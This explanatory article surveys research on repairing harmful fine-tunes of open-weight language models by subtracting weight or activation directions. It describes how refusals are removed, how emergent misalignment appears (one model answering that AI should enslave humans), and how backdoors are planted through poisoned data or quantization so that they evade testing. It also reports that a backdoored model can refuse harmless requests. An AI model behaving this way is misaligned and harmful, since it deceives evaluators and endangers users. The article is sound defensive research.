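# Undoing harmful fine-tunes of open-weight models by subtracting learned directions

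## Harmful fine-tunes and who would undo them

An open-weight language model, such as Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen, is a text-generating AI system whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Developers usually train these models to refuse dangerous requests, but after release other people can use and change them without the developer's oversight, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) note in *International AI Safety Report*. Anyone can train a copy further and publish the result. Some of these versions no longer refuse dangerous requests, some behave badly in general, and some contain a hidden trigger. Researchers have proposed repairing them by finding the part of the change that causes the harm and subtracting it, either from the parameters or from the model's internal signals as it runs. Critics doubt that the harmful part can be separated so cleanly,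 and prefer repairs fitted to each model.

### Weights, adapters and activations

A model's parameters are mostly weights, which are numbers arranged in large matrices. Fine-tuning means training a model further on new data, which changes its weights. The resulting model is called a fine-tune, and the model it started from is the base model, whether or not that model had already had safety training. Subtracting the base model's weights from the fine-tune's weights, number by number, gives the weight difference, which researchers also call a task vector.

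Full fine-tuning can change every weight. A cheaper method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), comes from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*. It freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product adds to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is far smaller than d or k. (Most software also multiplies BA by a constant, which one can fold into B.) Together, B and A form a LoRA adapter, a small file that people can share without the base model. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the file for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

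A toy case with two rows, two columns and rank 1 shows what an adapter does:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix},\quad A=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad W'=W+BA=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\0&3\end{pmatrix}$$

The base matrix turns the input (1, 1) into (2, 1), and the fine-tuned matrix turns it into (3, 3), so the adapter has added (1, 2). For any other input it adds some multiple of (1, 2), because A only sets how much of B to add.

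Vectors such as (2, 1) and (3, 3) are activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes from its weights and that, unlike the weights, change with each input. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each token (a word or piece of a word) has a running vector, called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and writes to. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the model that Nadaf (2026) studied in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, this vector holds 5,120 numbers and passes through 48 layers. A direction is an arrow in that 5,120-dimensional space, just as (1, 2) is an arrow in the plane. A 5,120-by-5,120 weight matrix has about 26 million entries, and a rank-16 adapter for it has about 164,000.

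### Three kinds of harmful change

The simplest harmful change is the loss of refusals. Some publishers cause it on purpose, by training on harmful questions with compliant answers or by deleting the pattern of activations that drives refusal. Others cause it by accident. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, raised the share of harmful requests the model answered unsafely from 6.2% to 75.4%.

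That figure depends heavily on the training recipe. With a LoRA adapter in place of full fine-tuning, 100 examples left the share at 2.4%, although 5,000 examples brought it to 44.8%. The full fine-tune also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 68.6% to 55.0%, so that recipe damaged much more than refusals. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports comparatively modest damage from ordinary benign data in its own setting, and notes that content filters flag some examples in datasets considered benign. Accidental loss does happen, but it varies too much between setups to give a single rate.

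In *You Snooze, You Lose*, Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026) trained adapters for eight professional domains on models that had only been pre-trained and so had never learned to refuse. Harmful requests succeeded 69.8% of the time on average, compared with 1.4% when the training data also included safety examples. Removing the adapter leaves a base model that doesn't refuse either, so a repair has to add refusal behaviour that the base model lacks.

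Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security holes. The model then gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The original GPT-4o gave none. The same thing happened with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, whose weights, unlike GPT-4o's, are public.

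Emergent misalignment is a different fault from lost refusals. Betley and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code misbehaved broadly but still mostly refused explicit harmful requests, while models trained to stop refusing complied with such requests but did not misbehave broadly. A repair that restores refusals may therefore have no effect on emergent misalignment.

A backdoor is a trained-in behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger, such as a word, phrase or topic, is present. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this dependence on a trigger to separate backdoors from general drift in a model's safety behaviour, and adds that one attack can produce both. Ordinary testing rarely exposes a backdoor. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) planted backdoors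 in adapters for a small security classifier, and accuracy on normal inputs stayed near 95% while the trigger worked almost every time. Emergent misalignment can be hidden in the same way. Some of the models that Betley and colleagues trained misbehaved only when the user's message contained a chosen word.

### How many there are, and who would repair them

The most detailed count of deliberate guardrail removal is *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, published in September 2026 by the AI security company 10a Labs. It covers Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, from January 2024 to early March 2026, and finds 12,360 repositories linked to guardrail removal: 3,471 original models, 8,164 compressed copies that run on ordinary computers, 547 merges with other models and 178 malicious datasets.

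These numbers are approximate. GPT-5 sorted the candidates in a single pass and no person checked a sample, so the error rate is unknown. The count includes models whose makers edited refusals out without fine-tuning, and it excludes accidental losses and hidden backdoors. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports 11,598 uncensored models, 25 of them with more than a million downloads each. That total isn't directly comparable because it also includes models that never had safeguards.

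Repair cannot prevent deliberate misuse by people who already have the weights. Many of the people who download these models want them as they are. Someone looking for a model that writes malware will not apply a repair, and will keep a copy of the original file if a corrected one replaces it online. Takedowns have the same limitation. After 10a Labs had collected its data, an account with 936 compressed copies disappeared from Hugging Face, but copies of those models still exist elsewhere.

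Subtracting a learned direction can protect people who don't want a fine-tune's harmful behavior. For example, a hospital's developer who downloads a medical adapter usually has neither its training data nor a set of safety examples, and gets no warning that the adapter makes the model answer any request. Hosting platforms could also use the method. According to Lin and colleagues, Hugging Face steps in only after users report a model. A repair that takes little compute would let a platform offer a corrected version beside the original.

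Fine-tuning services, which train a model on a customer's data and then run it for that customer, are in the best position to undo a harmful fine-tune. They have the base model, the data and the finished weights, and a customer who never receives the weights cannot go back to the unrepaired version.

Proposals make very different assumptions about what the defender knows and has, so their results are hard to compare. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) assumes a defender who has both the base and the fine-tuned weights but knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour it sets off. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) assumes a defender who knows the trigger but lacks the original weights. Other proposals require a few harmful requests paired with safe answers. Li and colleagues warn that if those examples illustrate a different harm from the one in the model, the defence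 may fail or even backfire.

### Why reversal is easy and repair is hard

Undoing a fine-tune completely takes one subtraction. In the toy case, W' − BA gives back W exactly. Hu and colleagues present this as a convenient way to switch a running model from one task to another, by subtracting the old adapter and adding a new one. Subtracting the whole weight difference undoes full fine-tuning in the same way. For a compressed copy, the result is only approximate because compression rounds the weights. But subtraction just returns the base model, which the user could have downloaded, and it removes the medical knowledge that made the adapter worth having.

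What the user wants is to subtract only the harmful part. Write the weight difference as

$$\Delta = U + H$$

where U is the useful part and H the harmful part. The user knows Δ and neither of the other two. In the toy case the adapter adds (1, 2) to the second column of W. Perhaps the useful training contributed (1, 0) and the harmful training (0, 2). Perhaps the useful part was (2, 1) and the harmful part (−1, 1). Both pairs add up to (1, 2), as do infinitely many others, and no amount of arithmetic on Δ alone can choose between them.

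Repairs differ mainly in where they get the missing information. One approach deliberately trains a harmful model and subtracts what that model learned. Another compares activations on harmful and harmless text. Others are fitted to the individual model, either by retraining it or by computing a correction from its own weights.

H has no obvious definition. Arazzi and colleagues offer a workable one. They take the correct target to be the adapter that the same training would have produced if the data had included safety examples, and H is the difference between the published adapter and that safer version. Researchers can measure H if they train both versions, but a user who has downloaded only one cannot. Treating the adapter as the sum of U and H also simplifies how it behaves. The weights add, but each layer works on the output of the layers before it, so the combined effect of U and H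 need not equal the sum of their separate effects.

With a backdoored model, it is easy to mistake everything learned in fine-tuning for the harmful part. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* points out that a harmless fine-tune would also learn to recognise the trigger phrase if its training text happened to contain it. Finding that a backdoored model is more sensitive to the phrase than its base therefore doesn't isolate the harmful change. The proper comparison is with a clean fine-tune, trained on text containing the same phrase, that learned no bad behaviour from it. TrojAI, a collection of test models for research on backdoor detection, includes clean models of this kind.

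### How to judge a repair

A repair should be judged by how much harm remains, how much skill the model keeps, how the model behaves under unusual prompts, and whether the repair still works when a publisher trains the model to resist it.

The usual measure of harm is the attack success rate, the share of harmful or triggered inputs that get the harmful output:

$$\text{attack success rate}=\frac{\text{inputs that get the harmful output}}{\text{harmful or triggered inputs tested}}$$

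Deciding what counts as harmful output is difficult. The crudest method searches each response for refusal phrases such as "I can't" and counts any response without one as harmful, even if it is nonsense. *CSULoRA* (2026), which proposes a repair for LoRA adapters, uses a phrase search and acknowledges that it does not measure how harmful a response is. The common alternative is to have a second AI model, called a judge, grade the response. Wang and colleagues use both a phrase search and a judge that scores responses from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help).

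Judge models make large errors. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) tested four of them on 596 responses that people had already labelled. A classifier built for the task caught 97% of the harmful responses, but about one in six of the responses it flagged was harmless. Three general chat models with grading instructions caught between 6% and 65%. These figures imply that the classifier would have reported an attack success rate of 53%, and the chat models 36%, 8% and 3%, compared with about 45% based on the human labels. The chat models were small and Gao did not tune their instructions, so a stronger judge may do much better.

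Asking several judges does not remove the problem. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that on some kinds of request judges agree almost unanimously and are still wrong. The choice of judge can also reverse a ranking. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes an attack that succeeded 24% of the time on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet by a rule-based count, but 64% and 36% with ChatGPT as the judge. A drop in attack success after a repair is therefore meaningful only if the same judge scored the same prompts before and after, and figures from different papers should not be ranked together.

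For emergent misalignment, the judge scores each answer from 0 to 100 on alignment and on coherence. Nadaf counts an answer as misaligned if alignment is below 30 and coherence is at least 50. The coherence rule keeps garbled text from being counted as misaligned, but it also means that a repair that left the model producing only gibberish would bring the misalignment rate to zero. The rate also depends on the questions. One group of insecure-code models gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a wider set of 48.

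Harm scores therefore need a measure of skill beside them. Testers look at the task for which the fine-tune was made, and at general tests such as MMLU. The right comparison on the task is with the fine-tuned model, since a "repair" that simply restores the base would pass any test of general ability and lose everything the user came for. For backdoors, *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* puts both demands into symbols. Let p be the probability that a model gives response y to a prompt x, θ the backdoored model, θ′ the repaired one, and τ(x) the same prompt with the trigger inserted. Then a good repair satisfies

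$$p_{\theta'}(y\mid\tau(x))\approx p_{\theta}(y\mid x)\quad\text{and}\quad p_{\theta'}(y\mid x)\approx p_{\theta}(y\mid x)$$

The repaired model answers a triggered prompt as though the trigger were absent, and answers everything else as before.

Standard test questions can miss harm that unusual prompts reveal. When Betley and colleagues asked their insecure-code models to answer as Python code, a format that resembled the training data, misaligned answers became more frequent and appeared even in models that had seemed fine on the plain questions. A repaired model might likewise pass the plain test but still misbehave when a prompt has the right format. The repair would then have achieved suppression, which makes a behaviour less frequent, rather than removal, which leaves nothing that a prompt, a small push to the activations or brief retraining can bring back.

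Most published results do not cover adaptive publishers, who know which repair users will apply and train the harmful fine-tune to survive it. Arazzi and colleagues, for instance, assume a publisher who may be careless or malicious but does not train against their repair, and they do not claim to stop one who does. This assumption is reasonable when a model loses its refusals by accident, because nobody is trying to defeat the repair. It is much weaker for backdoors, because whoever plants one already intends to deceive and, as Lelle notes, can test the adapter on any input before publishing it.

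## The case for subtracting a weight difference

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights. If training on harmful text moves them in a consistent direction, then moving them back along that direction should remove the harmful behaviour and keep whatever the fine-tune learned in other directions. Given the right vector, this takes one subtraction per weight and no training, and the repaired model needs no extra compute to run.

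The argument assumes that a repairer can estimate the harmful part H without knowing how the publisher trained the model, and that H acts separately enough from the useful part U that removing H leaves U intact.

### Negation and the toxicity experiment

The standard form of the idea comes from Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. With θ₀ for the base model's weights and θ_ft for the fine-tuned weights, task-vector negation subtracts a multiple of the task vector Δ from some model θ of the same design:

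$$\Delta=\theta_{ft}-\theta_0,\qquad \theta_{new}=\theta-\lambda\Delta$$

The scaling factor λ sets how much of the weight difference to subtract. Ilharco and colleagues tried several values and kept the one that did best on held-out data.

In the language experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI text generator, on online comments with high toxicity scores, after which 57% of its outputs were toxic. Subtracting the resulting task vector from the original GPT-2 Large reduced the toxic share of its outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%. Its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9.

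The comparisons make this result more convincing. A random vector of the same size left the toxic share at 4.8%, so the vector's direction mattered, not just its size. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments lowered the share only to 1.8%. Gradient ascent, which trains a model to predict the toxic text as badly as possible, brought toxic outputs to zero but raised perplexity above ten billion, so the model could no longer write coherent text. Negation also worked on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In the largest version, average accuracy on the eight image tasks it was meant to forget fell from 64.8% to 19.0%, while accuracy on ImageNet, a general image test, fell from 75.5% to 72.9%.

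Ilharco and colleagues used the toxic fine-tune only to compute the vector, which they then subtracted from a model that had never had the toxic training. None of this work repaired a compromised model. Someone repairing a model starts with a compromised one and has to estimate H from another source.

### Training a stand-in

One way to get an estimate is to train a harmful model on purpose. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, did this in a method called RESTA. They started from Llama-2-7B-Chat, a safety-trained Meta model, and trained a copy of it on 100 harmful questions with unsafe answers. The difference between that copy and the original is the estimate Ĥ. Subtracting it from a published fine-tune gives

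$$\theta_{repaired}=\theta_0+U+H-\lambda\hat H$$

Bhardwaj and colleagues describe subtracting Ĥ as adding a "safety vector", −Ĥ. The method assumes that different fine-tunes lose their safety in roughly the same direction, so one Ĥ can work for all of them.

They tested it with λ = 0.5 on five ordinary fine-tunes, three on general instructions (in Chinese, Hindi and English), one on code and one on mathematics. On three sets of harmful questions, the average share of harmful answers fell from 18.6% to 5.1% for LoRA adapters and from 9.2% to 1.5% for full fine-tunes. The original chat model's rate was about 1.5%. Performance on the fine-tunes' own tasks fell by 2.41% on average for adapters and 0.47% for full fine-tunes. For the adapter result, they also set a random 30% of the fine-tune's weight changes to zero and enlarged the rest to compensate.

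The repair was much weaker outside English. Bhardwaj and colleagues translated their own set of harmful questions into Vietnamese and Chinese and used them to test the Chinese and English adapters. The harmful share fell from 53.6% to 27.4% in Vietnamese and from 55.1% to 37.8% in Chinese, compared with 10.2% and 15.3% for the original chat model. The stand-in was trained on English questions and apparently captured only part of the problem. The experiment also does not show how RESTA handles a fine-tune made harmful on purpose, because all five fine-tunes had lost their safety by accident.

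A small example shows what an imperfect estimate costs. Suppose a model has only two weights and the fine-tune changed them by (0.6, 0.9). Of this, (0, 0.8) is skill and (0.6, 0.1) is harm. The repairer can't see that split, and the stand-in gives an estimated harm of (0.5, 0.2). This estimate contains some of the skill:

$$(0.5,\,0.2)\approx 0.83\times(0.6,\,0.1)+0.15\times(0,\,0.8)$$

Each unit of λ therefore removes about 83% of the harm and 15% of the skill.

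| λ | Weight change that remains | Harm that remains | Skill lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.1, 0.7) | 17% | 15% |
| 1.2 | (0, 0.66) | 0% | 17.5% |
| 2 | (−0.4, 0.5) | −67% | 29% |

Setting λ = 1.2 removes all the harm but also more than a sixth of the skill. At λ = 2 the harm component is negative, meaning the model has moved past its base in the opposite direction, and still more skill is lost. No value of λ removes all the harm and keeps all the skill, because λ changes only the length of the estimate and can't correct the error in its direction.

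Subtraction is harder in real models than in this example. Because the example has only two weights, every possible estimate is some combination of skill and harm. In a model with billions of weights, most of the error in an estimate may be neither skill nor harm, and subtracting it disturbs parts of the model that the fine-tune did not change. The repairer also cannot see directly how much harm remains and must choose λ from test results.

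### Using the developer's own safety training

Many developers publish both a pre-trained model and a chat version with safety training. The difference between their weights contains whatever the safety training changed, and nobody has to train a harmful model to obtain it. Bhardwaj and colleagues decided against using it as their safety vector because it also contains the changes from teaching the chat model to be helpful.

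Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, use that difference as a filter instead. For each layer that has an adapter, they compute an alignment matrix V and from it a projection matrix Ĉ:

$$V=W_{aligned}-W_{unaligned},\qquad \hat C=V(V^{\top}V)^{-1}V^{\top}$$

Multiplying the adapter's update ΔW by Ĉ keeps the part that lies in the space spanned by V's columns and discards the rest. Hsu and colleagues hypothesise that updates which point far away from the alignment matrix are the ones that damage safety. But a medical adapter also needs to change things that safety training never touched, so filtering every layer would destroy skill. Safe LoRA therefore compares each update with its filtered version and replaces it only if the two differ enough:

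$$\Delta W\leftarrow\hat C\,\Delta W\quad\text{if}\quad\cos(\Delta W,\hat C\,\Delta W)<t$$

The cosine is 1 when two updates point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The user sets the threshold t.

Hsu and colleagues mostly use a faster version, C = VVᵀ/‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. It takes under a hundredth of a second to compute, compared with about two seconds for Ĉ. Ĉ either keeps a direction or discards it, whereas C weights each direction by how strongly the chat training changed it. If V is a square matrix with an inverse, Ĉ keeps everything and the filter does nothing, but C still weakens the directions that chat training barely changed.

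To test the method on a mix of useful and harmful training data, they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarise conversations and added 100 harmful examples. The attack success rate, measured by searching for refusal phrases, was 45.45%. Filtering seven layers lowered it to 8.79%, while the summarisation score fell from 50.66% to 49.79%. They needed to filter about 11% of the layers for Llama-2 but about 35% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which they attribute to Llama-3's weaker safety training.

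Safe LoRA needs no training data, but someone still has to choose the threshold t. *SafeMERGE* (2025) applied Safe LoRA to four families of models and tuned t between 0.1 and 1.0. Tuning requires tests of both safety and skill, and someone who downloads an adapter may have neither.

### Shrinking the whole difference

The simplest repair makes no attempt to estimate H. It merges the fine-tune with its base by averaging their weights, which keeps a fraction k of the whole weight difference:

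$$\theta_{merged}=(1-k)\,\theta_0+k\,\theta_{ft}=\theta_0+k\Delta$$

In the two-weight example, k = 0.5 would leave half the harm and half the skill. In a real model, merging can remove almost all of the harm and keep the whole gain in skill. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on conversations between patients and doctors. The model's attack success rate on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions, rose from zero to 30.06% after fine-tuning and fell to 0.32% after merging. Its medical score, which measures how closely answers resemble a doctor's, rose from 0.524 to 0.571 after fine-tuning and was 0.574 after merging.

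This is evidence that behaviour is not proportional to the size of the weight change. A somewhat smaller change was still enough for the medical task but no longer enough to override refusals. This difference is not guaranteed, and the results vary. When Farn and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to use software tools, merging raised attack success on a second set of harmful instructions from 8.08% to 9.39%. They tested only harmless training data. They chose k by how well the merged model did its task, so the safety gain came without tuning for safety.

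Merging can only bring back refusals that the base model had, so it cannot help with the adapters that Arazzi and colleagues trained.

Merging also requires the base model's weights, which are usually public. When they are not, *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, 2024) showed that they can sometimes be reconstructed from several LoRA fine-tunes of the same model. Each fine-tune differs from the shared base only by a low-rank change, which makes it possible to solve for the base weights. Five fine-tunes sufficed for two image models, and eight to twelve for the language model Mistral-7B. The paper presents the method as an attack, since it can also undo safety training, and does not extend it to full fine-tunes.

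### When subtraction spares the rest of the model

A good estimate of H is not enough if removing H also changes how the model uses U. The property that rules this out is weight disentanglement, which Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, define for any set of task vectors. For one useful part and one harmful part, let f(x; θ) be the output of a model with weights θ on input x. Let D_U be the inputs that the useful training concerns and D_H the inputs that the harmful training concerns, with no overlap between them. The model is disentangled if, for scaling factors a and b within some range,

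$$f(x;\theta_0+aU+bH)=\begin{cases}f(x;\theta_0+aU)&\text{if }x\in D_U\\ f(x;\theta_0+bH)&\text{if }x\in D_H\\ f(x;\theta_0)&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A published fine-tune has a = b = 1, and subtracting H sets b to 0. The model then gives the same answers as before on useful inputs and the base model's answers on harmful ones, which is what a repairer wants.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measured how far CLIP departs from this ideal by counting how often one task vector changed the model's answers on another task's inputs. This interference was low close to the pre-trained weights and rose when they scaled the vectors beyond their original length. A randomly initialised network had no such region of low interference, so pre-training seems to create it. Fine-tuning a linear approximation of the model made forgetting cleaner. In the largest CLIP model, subtracting the resulting task vectors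 cut accuracy on the target tasks to 7.9%, compared with 18.0% for ordinary fine-tuning, with the same accuracy on the control task. However, this method has to be used during fine-tuning, so it can't repair a model that has already been fine-tuned in the ordinary way.

Weight disentanglement describes successful subtraction more than it explains it. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, make this criticism and look for a cause. For small weight changes, subtracting H leaves the useful outputs alone if

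$$H^{\top}\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)=0\quad\text{for every }x\in D_U$$

The gradient ∇f lists how much the output would change if each weight moved slightly. The condition therefore requires that H not change any combination of weights that the useful answers are sensitive to. Liu and colleagues prove that the condition holds if the two tasks rely on entirely separate internal features. They add that real tasks often share features, in which case the guarantee fails.

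Advocates can point to geometric evidence that different tasks change a model's weights in fairly separate directions. Ilharco and colleagues found that CLIP's task vectors are typically close to perpendicular, with the largest exceptions between similar tasks, such as recognizing digits in different datasets. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) reports that safety training with LoRA changes weights in directions that barely overlap with those the model already relied on. Similarity was usually below 0.1, compared with generally above 0.4 for full fine-tuning.

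This evidence is weaker than it looks. In a space with millions of dimensions, almost any two unrelated vectors are nearly at right angles, so a small cosine does not show that two behaviours are independent. The LoRA result also concerns safety that someone added on purpose, whereas a publisher's adapter may have learned its skill and its harm from the same examples.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, come closest to stating when negation is guaranteed to work. They analyse a single-layer transformer that learns two yes-or-no classification tasks. They prove that negation can remove one task and keep the other if the tasks are irrelevant to each other or contradictory (getting better at one makes the model worse at the other). For contradictory tasks, the scaling factor has to stay within limits that depend on how strongly the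 tasks conflict. The proof does not cover forgetting one of two aligned tasks, where learning one helps with the other.

Their experiment with coloured digits shows what goes wrong in that case. The model classified digits as odd or even, and they varied how colour related to the answer in two datasets. With irrelevant tasks, negation cut accuracy on the unwanted task to 50.34%, about chance, and left the other at 95.02%. With contradictory tasks, accuracy on the unwanted one fell to 4.97%. With aligned tasks, the best available setting was to leave out the unwanted task's vector and subtract nothing further, but accuracy on that task was still 90.51% because the model had learned it from the other task.

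A medical adapter could be in the same position if it learned one general habit of answering whatever the user asks, and that habit contributed to both its medical skill and its harmful behavior. The proof covers a network far simpler than any current language model, but Li and colleagues also checked its predictions on Phi-1.5, which has 1.3 billion parameters.

Of the three kinds of harmful change, backdoors fit this theory best, because an input either contains the trigger or doesn't. With lost refusals, some inputs fall into both sets. For example, a question about a lethal dose is a medical question and possibly a dangerous request. Emergent misalignment appears on questions unrelated to the training data, so D_H has no clear boundary.

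### Subtracting a backdoor

Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, applied negation to backdoors in CLIP. Their method, TBAR (trigger removal by backdoor arithmetic), repairs the compromised model itself and doesn't need the original weights. It has three steps:

1. Collect a small set of images that contain the trigger, each with the wrong label that the attacker wants.
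2. Fine-tune the backdoored model θ_b on them, which strengthens the backdoor and gives new weights θ_{b+t}.
3. Subtract a multiple of that change from the backdoored model:

$$\hat\tau=\theta_{b+t}-\theta_b,\qquad\theta_{repaired}=\theta_b-\lambda\hat\tau$$

They first planted backdoors in image classifiers by poisoning 3% of the training data in three datasets. The triggers were a small square patch (BadNet), faint noise over the whole image (Blended) and a slight warping (WaNet). Before repair, the classifiers gave the attacker's label to more than 91% of triggered images in every case. With 2,000 triggered examples, TBAR brought this below 2% in every case, but reduced accuracy on clean images by about 4% on average. A vector estimated on one dataset also worked on models trained on two others.

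A larger test backdoored all of CLIP using 500,000 captioned images. It also added BadCLIP, a patch that attackers optimise specifically against CLIP. TBAR used 1,500 triggered examples this time. The table compares TBAR with CleanCLIP, a defence that trains the model further on 100,000 clean examples. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then accuracy on clean images, for the larger of the two CLIP models.

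| Attack | Before repair | CleanCLIP | TBAR, known trigger | TBAR, unknown trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 99.93% / 74.89% | 1.38% / 68.99% | 0.14% / 74.16% | 15.28% / 74.26% |
| Blended | 99.94% / 74.76% | 0.27% / 69.29% | 0.19% / 74.25% | 1.20% / 73.68% |
| WaNet | 99.80% / 74.76% | 0.07% / 70.63% | 0.19% / 74.08% | 0.00% / 74.42% |
| BadCLIP | 99.97% / 74.83% | 73.63% / 70.56% | 0.14% / 72.67% | no result |

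When the defender knows the trigger, the repair is nearly complete, even against the attack that defeats CleanCLIP. Much of this success comes from knowing the trigger, since gradient ascent on the same triggered examples did about as well as TBAR on this model. But gradient ascent has to be stopped at the right moment, because training beyond one or two passes through the data often sharply reduced clean accuracy, while TBAR stayed stable.

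The defender usually doesn't know the trigger, so Abdelraheem and colleagues also tested subtraction with a substitute. They used DECREE, a tool that searches for a small pattern that makes the model represent all images similarly. They used this pattern as the trigger, found which label it produced, and built the training examples from it. They kept increasing λ for a while after the substitute trigger had stopped working, because the real backdoor continued to weaken. This left attack success for BadNet at 15.28% on the larger model and 0.33% on the smaller one. There is no result for BadCLIP because DECREE cannot detect it. Subtraction did much better than gradient ascent with the same substitute triggers, which left attack success at 49.32% for BadNet and 99.93% for Blended.

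These are strong results for image models, where the harmful behaviour is a single wrong label. A backdoor in a language model can trigger open-ended behaviour, which would make it harder for a defender to write the training examples in step 1.

### Backdoors that appear on compression

*Quantization as a Malicious Task* (Yang, Tsai and Yu, 2026) extended subtraction to language models, using it against an unusual type of backdoor. Quantization compresses a model by rounding its weights to a small set of allowed values. An attacker can train a model that behaves well at full precision but misbehaves once someone quantizes it, so tests on the published file find nothing. The danger is practical because compressed copies made up about two thirds of the repositories that 10a Labs counted.

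Here the defender can compute the suspicious weight difference directly, without a stand-in. If W is the published model and Q(W) its quantized version, the method, called QVec, takes the rounding change δ, subtracts a multiple of it from the published weights, and quantizes the result:

$$\delta=Q(W)-W,\qquad W'=W-\lambda\delta,\qquad W_{deployed}=Q(W')$$

If the allowed values are whole numbers, a weight of 2.4 rounds to 2, so δ = −0.4. With λ = 0.5, the corrected weight is 2.6, which rounds to 3. On a fixed grid like this, the correction changes the deployed model only where it moves a weight past the midpoint between two allowed values, so weights that were already close to an allowed value round as before.

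QVec worked well on image classifiers at 8 bits per weight. In one test on ResNet-18, a standard image network, attack success fell from 98.24% to 0.14%. QVec was less reliable at 4 bits, where rounding is coarser. With MobileNetV2, a smaller network, between 9% and 18% of attacks still succeeded, depending on the attack and on how much accuracy the defender would give up. In another 4-bit test, no value of λ met the stricter accuracy requirement, so the procedure left the model unrepaired.

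Yang and colleagues used three attacks on language models. The first made Gemma-2B insert a chosen keyword into its answers, the second made it refuse harmless requests, and the third made StarCoder-1B write insecure code. They compared QVec with adding random noise to the weights before quantizing.

| Behaviour and format | Full precision | Quantized, no repair | Random noise | QVec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
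| Keyword inserted, 8-bit | 0.07% | 92.9% | 2.73% | 0.07% |
| Keyword inserted, 4-bit (FP4) | 0.07% | 80.4% | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Harmless request refused, 8-bit | 1.6% | 25.9% | 7.2% | 3.4% |
| Harmless request refused, 4-bit (FP4) | 2.4% | 60.7% | 3.73% | 10.3% |
| Code secure, 8-bit | 49% | 2.7% | 48.4% | 77% |
| Code secure, 4-bit (FP4) | 76.8% | 3.4% | 66.9% | 90.0% |

QVec greatly reduced the harmful behaviour in every row, but so did random noise, which beat QVec on refusals at 4 bits. In the GPT-2 experiment, the main evidence that the direction mattered was that a random vector had no effect. Here, much of the benefit seems to come from disturbing a fragile arrangement of rounded weights in any direction. The insecure-code results are the best evidence that QVec's direction helps, since QVec clearly outperformed noise in both formats.

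QVec usually reduced general ability only slightly, but in NF4, another 4-bit format, it lowered Gemma-2B's MMLU score from 38.9% to 31.9% while removing the inserted keyword. When samples of the attack are available, the procedure also measures attack success to choose λ. A defender without samples would have to rely on accuracy alone, and might choose a value that preserves the model's skill but leaves part of the backdoor in place. QVec does not address ordinary backdoors, which are already active at full precision.

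## The case for editing directions in a model's activations

Subtracting a weight difference requires an estimate of how harmful training changed billions of weights. Advocates of activation editing start from the behaviour instead, arguing that a transformer represents many behaviours, such as refusing a request, along one or a few directions in the residual stream. A repairer can find such a direction by comparing the model's activations on two sets of prompts, and then remove or strengthen it. This doesn't require the publisher's training data, and some versions don't require the base model either.

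The target is also much smaller, at 5,120 numbers for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct compared with about 14 billion for a full weight difference. But the argument holds only if the behaviour depends on a few directions and nothing the user wants to keep depends on the same ones.

### The refusal direction

The best-known example dates from 2024, when Arditi and colleagues identified a single direction that controls refusal. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, describe how to find it. Run the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, and average the activations for each set at a chosen layer and token position. The difference-in-means direction is one average minus the other:

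$$r=\mu_{harmful}-\mu_{harmless}$$

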